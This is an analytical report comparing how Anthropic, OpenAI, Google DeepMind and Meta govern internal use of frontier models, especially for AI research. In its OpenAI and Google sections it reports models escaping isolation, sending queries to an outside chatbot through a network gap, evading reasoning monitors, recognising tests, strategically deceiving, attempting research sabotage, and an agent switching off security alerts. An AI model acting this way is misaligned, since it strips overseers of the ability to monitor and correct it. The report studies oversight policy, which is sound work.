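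Outside review comes later still, if it comes at all. Anthropic's policy requires it only when a risk report covers highly capable models and omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can also request a review, but it had never done so when The Next Web wrote about the August report. METR reviewed part of that report under a separate arrangement with Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November, 83 days after the report came out. Under the formal process, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report.

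### The six questions applied

Version 3.4 contains a duty to disclose and a duty to delay. Anthropic must disclose an internal model when it determines that the model's risks are significantly greater than those already analysed, but this duty does not require it to stop anything. The duty to delay can stop both development and deployment. It begins when a highly capable model exists or is imminent and one of the scenarios about competitors applies. Because Anthropic uses "deployed" for internal as well as public use, the natural reading is that such a delay could cover staff use, including for AI research. The policy does not say this explicitly, and the qualifier "as needed" leaves Anthropic to decide which activities have to wait.

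In the leading scenario, the duty to delay could start before training, because a highly capable model need only be imminent. The policy has no written safety exemption, but the company has little need for one because it decides for itself what must be delayed.

Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows from it, then inform the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already create. The board can also change the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but the AI research threshold changed in two of the four updates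 that followed the rewrite.

The policy can apply to internal research use, but only in rare circumstances, and Anthropic judges whether they have arisen. The pre-2026 versions came closer to binding the company, because the duty not to train without adequate safeguards did not depend on what other companies did.

### The reasons for the rewrite and the objections to it

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on the whole industry. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also found fixed lists of safeguards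 for future models too rigid, and now prefers to focus on what a developer has to demonstrate.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as writing that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, so the company had a strong interest in finding that no model had crossed one. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

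The November declaration gives his argument some support. Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, based on models that did not yet exist, once crossing it no longer threatened to stop the company's work. But METR had published its assessment five days earlier, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had other reasons to be candid. The declaration also shows a drawback of the change, since a finding that could once have halted training now leads mainly to more disclosure.

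Critics think Anthropic dropped its promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate limits on their returns. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, thinks the rewrite of Anthropic's policy confirmed this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. Replacing the pledge breaks a promise to any employee who joined because of it, even if the replacement is well argued.

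Gallagher also objects to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with California's SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. She describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. The detailed promises about internal models are therefore in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary.

The collective-action argument is strongest against a long pause by one company, which could make Anthropic lose its position while doing little to slow anyone else. It is much weaker against a short, fixed assessment before staff get access. That assessment would take days, and Anthropic accepted a longer delay when it put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's reasons for removing the open-ended duty to pause in the rewrite don't explain why version 3.4 requires no check before internal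 research use.

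## What does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework require of models used only inside the company?

OpenAI's framework is stricter than Anthropic's on one point, because it calls for tests before staff start using certain new models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April, covers "significant agents deployed only internally" as well as models the company plans to release. But if a model's danger is that it speeds up AI research, security is the only safeguard OpenAI lists for it until it can do the research entirely by itself. In a November 2026 post on its website, the company described a stricter practice, in which a model has to pass a safety review before staff use it for everyday work, but the framework contains no such rule.

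### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI policies, it limited both deployment and development based on a model's risk level. In a later list of its safety practices, OpenAI said it would not release a model above "Medium" risk until safeguards had brought the score back down to Medium.

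In the 2025 version, OpenAI dropped the lower capability levels, which had played no part in its decisions, and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It reaches Critical when there is a real risk that it creates a "qualitatively new threat vector", a way of causing such harm that has no close precedent.

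A model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and suitable security while it is in development. A model at Critical needs the safeguards during development too, "irrespective of deployment plans". The framework then lists specific safeguards for each of the three dangers that OpenAI tracks:

| Danger | Safeguards at High | Safeguards at Critical |
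|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High-standard security; protection against misuse before external deployment | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
| Cyberattacks | High-standard security; protection against misuse for external deployment; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | The same |
| AI self-improvement | High-standard security | The same |

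In 2025, OpenAI moved self-improvement out of a broader category called Model Autonomy and made it a separate one. It did so because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and could have severe consequences that are hard to predict.

A model rates High in self-improvement if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It rates Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". This would be shown either by an agent that is better than human research scientists or by a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

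The two levels are far apart. If AI made OpenAI's research four times as fast as in 2024, the company would make four years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace in one year without ever showing the second sign. The speedup METR estimates for Anthropic, to about twice its earlier pace, would fall far short of it. The second sign would also appear late, because the pace must last several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm from this sign that a model was at Critical. The first sign could appear sooner, but OpenAI would have to judge when an agent has become better than its scientists.

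### A High model that never leaves the company

Suppose OpenAI trains an agent that reaches High in self-improvement but in no other category, gives it to all its researchers, and never releases it. The framework applies because the agent substantially raises the frontier of capability. Before deploying it, even internally, OpenAI has to run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

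If the agent's security meets the High standard, the company has done everything the list requires. Security controls protect the model from theft but don't limit how much research it does. OpenAI treats High in this category mainly as an early warning. By the time a model reaches it, the company wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. That is a sensible reason to have an early level, but a model can keep speeding up work on its successors while OpenAI prepares.

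On a more demanding reading, the framework's general rule applies before staff get the agent. The rule requires safeguards at High to sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment, and OpenAI itself writes of agents "deployed only internally". But the committee would still have to decide what counts as sufficient for research acceleration, with only the word "security" as guidance. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for any model at High in any category. OpenAI leaves for later the question of how such autonomy should affect internal deployment.

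The framework's scope also has gaps, because it applies only if a deployment might reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not already address. Once OpenAI has written a report for a model at the High threshold, a more capable successor that stays clearly below Critical may not need a new one. The words "significant" and "substantial" also leave room for judgement, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

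OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and find that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision split experts on AI safety and security. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, requires the company to delay only if competitors are far behind or have shown that their own models are safe.

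The first released model to reach High in self-improvement came in November 2026. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls it "our first externally released model" to meet that threshold. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model had met it earlier. OpenAI had announced its automated research intern two months before, and an assistant that completes research tasks of several days is close to the definition of High. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for declaring the result, and also notes that staff had been using the new models internally under controls similar to those for customers.

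The gap may be narrower in practice than the list suggests, because a model that writes excellent research code will often be good at breaking into computers. GPT-6.2 Astra is also at Critical in cybersecurity. A model at High in cybersecurity needs protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, whatever its level in self-improvement. Much therefore depends on how OpenAI applies this requirement, and its application has been in dispute since February 2026.

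### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that month as its first model at the High level in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI announced in the introduction to the safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model also showed long-range autonomy, which it had no robust way to test for. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

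The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. Its explanation of the danger of a cyber-capable model escaping control describes a model that can bypass OpenAI's safeguards "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". But an explanation of a danger is a weak basis for an exception, and the list of safeguards in the next column does not include this condition.

Another passage in the framework counts more heavily against OpenAI's reading. It gives a model's inability to act autonomously as an example of what the company could argue in a report on misalignment safeguards. It is therefore up to OpenAI to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the report, and the lack of a good test makes that harder. On OpenAI's reading, the lack of a test instead removes the need for the safeguards. The better reading is that the duty applied to GPT-5.3-Codex as soon as OpenAI deployed it internally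 on a large scale.

The disputed requirement concerns internal use, but critics raised the matter when the model was released. If OpenAI had used the model only internally, it would have published no safety report for them to compare with the framework. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership decide what the framework's wording means.

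### The rewrite announced in August 2026

When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new document is a companion to the Preparedness Framework and explains how OpenAI's practices fit the laws in California and the EU. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework.

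According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because most of it dates from December 2023 and no longer suits the systems the company now builds. The announcement followed the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's finding on 7 August that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes this more modestly as a plan to "evolve" the framework.

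According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in the July attack because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. This points to a weakness in the framework. Safeguards that depend on a capability threshold do not take effect if the company underestimates the model, and an unreleased model has no outside users who might notice the mistake.

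The announcement also came later than OpenAI had expected. In the 2025 framework, the company wrote that it had no models at Critical and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced the rewrite eleven days after finding that a model might have reached it. In November it released two models that it rated Critical in cybersecurity, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's own rule required it to halt development at Critical until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so the release implies that it believes it now has them. The 2025 framework does not describe these safeguards. In the system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI states that it applied "our strongest safeguards yet", which compares them with earlier safeguards but does not define the standard.

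The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appeared to still be in force at the start of December 2026. There was no sign that OpenAI had published a newer one, and the November system card still uses the 2025 categories and levels.

### A safety review before everyday use

OpenAI set out its current practice on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, each with a different mix of alignment, isolation, monitoring, and filters that block dangerous requests or actions. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The most detailed account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

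In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in an isolated environment without internet access. It relies on isolation and monitoring here because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

In internal deployment, staff use the model for their work outside the isolated environment, for example through a version of ChatGPT for employees. The model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Before this stage, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily people and other models can monitor it. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and others replay records of earlier staff sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI also uses the same filters as in its public products to block help with cyberattacks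 and biological weapons.

When OpenAI deploys a model externally, it runs further tests, publishes a system card and, if the model is among the most capable, has outsiders test it. It also reviews the alerts that its monitors raised while staff were using the model.

The review before internal deployment is the closest OpenAI's published practice comes to a check before internal use. But it governs when a model leaves isolation, and staff can already use the model for research before then. OpenAI says one reason for strict controls in the research stage is that research can involve larger set-ups than public products do, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A similar team could presumably test training methods for the next model inside the same isolated environment. Isolation reduces the danger that a model will attack other systems or leak data,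 but the ideas and results researchers get from it can still speed up AI development.

OpenAI extended its monitoring in steps, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rules in place in August. Classifiers examined a model's internal activity at each token, or short piece of text, that it produced and passed anything suspicious to automated investigators. If an alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. These rules applied to reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as the Sol series, and to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

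According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring also covered staff use of Codex by late October. By November it covered all internal use of frontier models with tools.

An incident on 20 September gives some evidence of how this works. A model in training got through a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, that a person began to look at it three minutes later, and that the team stopped the run after two and a half hours. That seems to be much later than the 30-minute rule allowed, unless someone had at first dismissed the alert. Under the practice described in November, the system stops a research run automatically once monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

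Tests run before internal deployment may also become less reliable as models improve. In the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI reported that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose much of its value where it matters most. In *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that evidence justifying confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. It also describes an agent that switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. OpenAI knows about this case because it monitors internal work, but the case also shows how a model with internal access can weaken that monitoring.

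The rules on High and Critical are commitments because they state what OpenAI will or won't do. The three stages and the monitoring are current practice. OpenAI requires its own teams to pass the review, but it can change that requirement without issuing a new version of its framework. The Safety Advisory Group's role is also looser in practice, since the framework has it review the test results of every covered model, whereas in the November description it "may" review the decisions at each stage. The practice is still stricter than the commitments, because OpenAI tests alignment before everyday internal use even for a model rated High only in self-improvement.

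### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI has also proposed a check on training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that written safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", much as Anthropic does with the recommendations it will not follow alone. OpenAI adds that each new level of AI capability makes it hard to write safety cases as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

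The guidelines cover what such a document should contain. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the measures:

- Developers should remove training tasks that reward a model for cheating, and penalise attempts to hack the test environment.
- They should track how often a model recognises a test, and set levels at which they will stop.
- Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide what it is thinking.
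- Developers should attack their own isolated environments with models from the current training run, to find gaps before the model does.
- They should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, and have live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

OpenAI published these proposals as its current thinking, asked for comments and was still working on a framework to codify them. If it adopted them as a rule, it would have to produce evidence during training, earlier than Anthropic's risk reports and whether or not the model had reached a capability threshold.

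The guidelines would still not control research use because, as The Indian Express notes, they apply to reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment. A team could complete the documentation, finish the run and have its researchers use the model the next day. The safety case would have dealt with the dangers of training that model, but not with how much the model might speed up work on its successor. OpenAI's framework addresses that separately, requiring security at the High capability threshold and a halt to development at the Critical threshold.

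## What does Google DeepMind's framework require of large internal deployments?

Google DeepMind requires internal approval before staff use a model to automate AI research, but only if the model has reached particular capability levels. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a comparable rule that names this use. But Google schedules its full test for those levels before a model's release, and by then staff may have been using the model for months.

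### How the framework came to cover internal use

Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, becoming the third frontier developer with such a policy, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The framework's thresholds, called critical capability levels, are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists the four areas it covered: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D), Google's term for AI research.

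Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, introduced safety cases for all critical levels. A governance body would review each safety case, and "general availability deployment" would happen only if the body approved the case (Google DeepMind, 2025). This requirement applied to public release, so staff could use the model for research without approval.

Version 2.0 also mentioned a pause. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google might put deployment or further development on hold if the available safeguards were not enough. Google did not promise to do so, and it dropped this language from later versions.

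Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September 2025, extended the review to "large scale internal deployments" of models at its ML R&D levels. In the announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) reasoned that such models might act in ways nobody had directed, and that developers would probably build them into AI development.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April 2026. It was the newest version Google DeepMind listed at the end of July, and there was no sign of a later one at the start of December.

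### From "large scale" to "high-risk"

Google never defined "large scale" in version 3.0, so the rule might not have covered a team of fifty researchers training the next model.

In version 3.1, Google replaced the term with "high-risk internal deployments". It defines these as releases to Google employees "for use cases with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios", and gives building internal security infrastructure and automating ML R&D as examples. The document's list of changes does not mention the new term, but it matters a good deal for internal research. Under the new definition, the fifty researchers need approval if they use the model to automate their experiments, while a writing assistant for the whole company probably does not. In its review, Google may still take into account that a small deployment poses less risk.

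Google could read "automating" to exclude assistance, such as when a model writes most of a researcher's code but the researcher chooses the experiments and interprets the results. METR attributed most of AI's contribution to Anthropic's faster progress to models that assisted people, so that reading would exclude much of the use that speeds up research.

### Which models need a review

Google requires approval for high-risk internal use at three levels:

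| Level | Definition | Required before high-risk internal use |
|---|---|---|
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | The model has "been used to accelerate AI development", with AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A safety case, and a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ML R&D automation level 1 | The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" | The same |
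| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked level) | The model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | A finding that the remaining risk is acceptable |

The acceleration level is a poor trigger for a review in advance because it describes something that has already happened. If Google's researchers started using a new model in January and it had clearly sped up AI progress by June, the model would reach the level in June, so the rule would not have required a review in January. Google does not explain whether staff would need approval to keep using the model in June.

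The automation level works better as a trigger because it depends on what a model can do, which Google can test before staff rely on the model. But it is a high bar, since a model that could replace a team at twice the cost of the people would not reach it, whereas Anthropic's threshold allows AI to cost up to five times as much. "Any team" could mean either that automating one team is enough or that the model must be able to automate whichever team Google picks.

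### What happens if a model fails the review

Google DeepMind writes that high-risk internal deployments "take place only after" the reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable, so a failed review blocks that use of the model. Staff can improve the safeguards and resubmit the case, and Google sets no limit on how long this may take.

Google requires these safeguards for external and high-risk internal deployment, but "not further development", so the block does not stop training. Staff may also keep using the model for work that does not count as high-risk. If a model is already in use when Google finds that it has reached a level, the framework does not explicitly require Google to withdraw it. Google promises to send important changes to a safety case back to the reviewers and says this "might result in updates".

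Only the security condition also applies to further development. Google recommends security at about the third of RAND's five levels for a model at the acceleration level, and about the fourth for one at the automation level. This condition may be why METR counts Google among the companies that set conditions for halting development. But Google can also accept weaker security that it judges adequate, for example because similar models elsewhere have the same level of protection.

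Like OpenAI's security rule, the review does little about the speed of research. The safeguards Google suggests, such as monitoring, audits and limits on what the model can do, guard against sabotage and misuse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists another danger of ML R&D, that AI progress could become too fast for human oversight and governance to respond.

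Google's rule has one advantage over its two rivals' pledges in that it does not depend on what competitors do. Google may consider rival models when deciding whether a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks is safe to release, but its corresponding list of factors for ML R&D does not include rival models.

For those misuse dangers, Google requires deployment safeguards only before external release. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. A model that reached Google's critical level for cyberattacks but none of the three levels above could therefore go into wide internal use without a review. OpenAI, by contrast, requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model at its High level in cybersecurity.

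### The tracked level added in 2026

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google introduced tracked capability levels for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. Of the two levels, only the one for stealth and situational awareness affects internal use. The other concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its deployment safeguards apply only to external release.

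In version 3.0, Google used almost the same definition for an exploratory critical level, with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning as a possible safeguard. It called that part of the framework "illustrative only" and set no conditions for accepting the risk. The tracked level that replaced it ranks lower but imposes duties on Google. Once a model reaches this level, Google must periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk internal use. If the risk is unacceptable without further safeguards, Google must add them.

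The general approval rule also applies, so a new high-risk use has to wait until the reviewers accept the risk. They can accept it if the safeguards work, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second judgment relies heavily on tests of how the model tends to behave, and a model that can evade oversight may also be able to hide those tendencies during testing.

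Version 3.0 also had an exploratory level for models that could undermine human control even while Google monitored their reasoning. Google was still researching what to do about such models, and version 3.1 has no equivalent level. A model this capable would still be above the tracked level, but Google would not have to write a safety case unless the model had also reached one of the ML R&D levels.

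### When Google runs the tests

A review before internal use is useful only if Google already knows which level the model has reached. Google DeepMind schedules its critical capability assessment, the full test against all the levels, "prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model, but schedules none before internal deployment.

Suppose Google assesses Model A in February and releases it. Model B finishes training in May, staff start using it to automate research in June, and Google plans to release it in October. Google could wait until October to fully assess Model B. If Model B had reached the automation level in May, staff should have had approval to use it this way in June, but Google might not know this until October.

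Google guards against this by promising to manage risk throughout development "as appropriate", running lighter checks on various versions of a model after post-training, and setting alert thresholds somewhat below the critical levels. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that the thresholds are lower so that, if a model is below them, Google can assume that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical levels.

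That assumption holds only while progress between tests stays within the buffer, which is less likely when a model speeds up AI research. Google can test more often or lower the alert threshold if progress gets too fast for the buffer, but it decides when to do so. Requiring a test before staff use a model for research would close the gap more directly.

### What Google found in its Gemini models

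Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither ML R&D level, and reported the same of Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The main evidence was RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a skilled person several hours each. Google used five of the seven tasks because the other two needed internet access. For Gemini 3 Pro, it allowed 16 two-hour attempts at each task and, for most tasks, counted the best result. A score of 1 matches a solution written by a human expert.

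Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in its Deep Think mode, which uses more computation for reasoning. In one task, the newer model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google DeepMind still placed the average below the alert threshold, but it gave no figure for that threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how close 1.27 was.

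For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind inferred that a model below the warning level for automation could not yet substantially accelerate AI progress. It argued that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of researchers' work, so a model that does poorly on it is unlikely to speed up research as a whole. This is reasonable for a weak model. But once models score above the human reference, the argument depends on an unpublished threshold, and a model can speed up research by helping people long before it can replace a team. Under the framework, Google can use information about its own research progress to judge the ML R&D levels. That would be better evidence of acceleration, but Google published none in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

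The November report also deals with internal use directly. Outside testers, whom Google does not name, examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research while working on it autonomously. They found that it did this better than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps. They concluded that it probably could not cause a catastrophe this way during internal deployment, and Google's experts agreed. The testers also found a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google considered severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness to carry it out.

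Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this situational awareness. It succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. In one, the model has to notice that a setting limits the length of its answers and change it to finish the task. Its results on other challenges were uneven, and Google placed it below the alert threshold. Two months later, version 3.1 of the framework made these abilities a trigger for requirements on internal use.

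The February results are weak evidence about the models Google's researchers were using by the autumn. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists several newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card Google updated on 13 October 2026.

### Who decides, and what Google may change

The reviewer is "the appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify. Version 3.1's new governance section mentions only legal, compliance and safety reviews with ways to escalate a problem. In an April post, Google DeepMind (2025) described two internal bodies that could plausibly be involved: the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures, and the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group. The framework does not give either of them the job of approving internal use. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked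 levels but calls the governance section thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on Google's own judgment with little outside accountability.

The framework does not exempt safety research, so a safety team that wanted to use a model at one of the three levels to automate its ML research would need the same approval as any other team. The framework also has no waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days, and a model that has reached none of the levels is acceptable to deploy immediately.

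Google can change the framework when it chooses, after review by its own governance bodies. In version 3.0, it promised to update the framework at least once a year, and in version 3.1 it promises to review it at least once a year. Google does not commit to telling the public about a model that only its staff use. If a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities.

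## How do Meta, xAI and other developers treat internal use?

Meta and xAI both rewrote their frameworks in the first half of 2026. Meta added a test of how well a model can do AI research, and it now counts giving a model to its own staff as deployment. xAI removed its one rule on internal use, along with its only numerical limits.

### Meta's two frameworks

Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta rated models by whether they would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that nobody could cause it without the model. If Meta rated a model High, it would not release the model and would let only a core research team use it. If Meta rated a model Critical, it would stop development. In version 1.1, Meta explained that this applied if it could not mitigate the risk.

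The limit on access at High restricted internal use, but it would have done little to slow AI research. A model's research ability could not trigger the limit, and a core research team, the group most likely to use a model to build its successor, would have kept access.

Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026. Meta announced it together with a safety report on Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4. The new framework still covers the two kinds of misuse and adds loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down a powerful AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability.

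Meta doesn't try to list every harm that might follow from this. It tracks two controls that it relies on today, its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and its ability to monitor the model in operation. One way to lose the first is for AI development to speed up until new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. Meta therefore tests whether a model could contribute to such a speed-up, and it does so in two stages:

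- **Checkpoint.** Meta tests whether the model can consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. A model that cannot do this, and that passes the other loss-of-control checks, gets the lowest rating.
- **Enhanced evaluation.** Meta tests whether the model can autonomously complete research tasks typical of a senior research engineer who works on improving AI at Meta, or whether AI progress is speeding up substantially compared with historical rates.

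If the second stage indicates that the model could substantially contribute to the scenario, Meta analyses it further, including with safety cases, and rates it High or Critical. Meta therefore has an AI research threshold, but it is part of the loss-of-control category and has no safeguards of its own. The threshold is fairly low compared with Google's automation level, which requires AI that can replace a whole team.

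The measure of faster progress is less useful for a decision about internal use than the test of research tasks, which Meta can run before its researchers start relying on the model. To measure progress, Meta would look for models that saturate at least two recent benchmarks per field within 18 months, each within six months of its publication, in several fields such as mathematics and science. Suppose models saturate a mathematics benchmark published in January by June, and another published in October by the following March. The pattern would hold for mathematics after 14 months, but Meta would still have to see it in other fields. The result also depends on how hard the benchmarks are, since models can saturate an easy one quickly even if progress is no faster than before.

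### What Meta requires before its staff get access

Meta's definition of deployment includes internal deployment, in which models are available only to Meta personnel. Meta also writes that loss of control may be about as likely with internal deployment as with any other kind. It may deploy a model rated High only after it has put safeguards in place and validated that they reduce the risk to the lowest level. Together, these passages mean that staff may not use a model rated High for its research ability until Meta has done this. In its list of specific safeguards, OpenAI requires only security for a model rated High in self-improvement.

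But Meta also warns that not every requirement applies to every kind of deployment, and it does not list the ones that apply to internal deployment. It also does not schedule a test before staff get access. It promises a preliminary assessment before it tries a more capable model on a small share of its product users, but it promises no such step for employees. Meta typically repeats its evaluations as a model nears or completes training, so it may well have the results before staff get access.

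The framework has a clearer rule for cyberattacks. Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If the model has at least a 75% chance of solving them in ten tries, in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High for the planned kind of deployment, and "such deployment will not be implemented" until the model has gone through harder tests. Meta applies its cyber tests to internal deployment too. If *p* is the chance of success in a single try and the tries are independent, the model reaches the limit when

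$$1-(1-p)^{10} \ge 0.75, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge 0.13$$

A model that solves a typical simple challenge about one time in eight would therefore have to wait for more tests. Most current frontier models can probably reach that rate. Meta may therefore temporarily keep a model from staff because it can hack, but the framework has no similar provisional hold for a model that passes the checkpoint for research ability.

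It is also unclear what safeguards would work against a speed-up in research. Monitoring and access controls can prevent theft and sabotage, but the danger in Meta's scenario is that evaluators cannot keep up, so Meta would have to evaluate faster or limit how much its researchers use the model. In the near term, Meta plans to detect dangerous behaviour, prepare safety cases, ensure its models can still be monitored, and track how autonomous research affects the pace of progress. Tracking the pace would help Meta notice a speed-up, but none of these plans would slow the research.

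The rewrite also changed the measure at Critical from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may now continue development once it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to the lowest level. This is a smaller change than the new label suggests, because Meta had only promised to stop if it could not mitigate the risk. The new version is stricter about which models it covers, since a model now only has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe rather than uniquely enable it. However, Meta no longer promises to limit a High model to a core research team, only to put "heightened access controls" on its weights.

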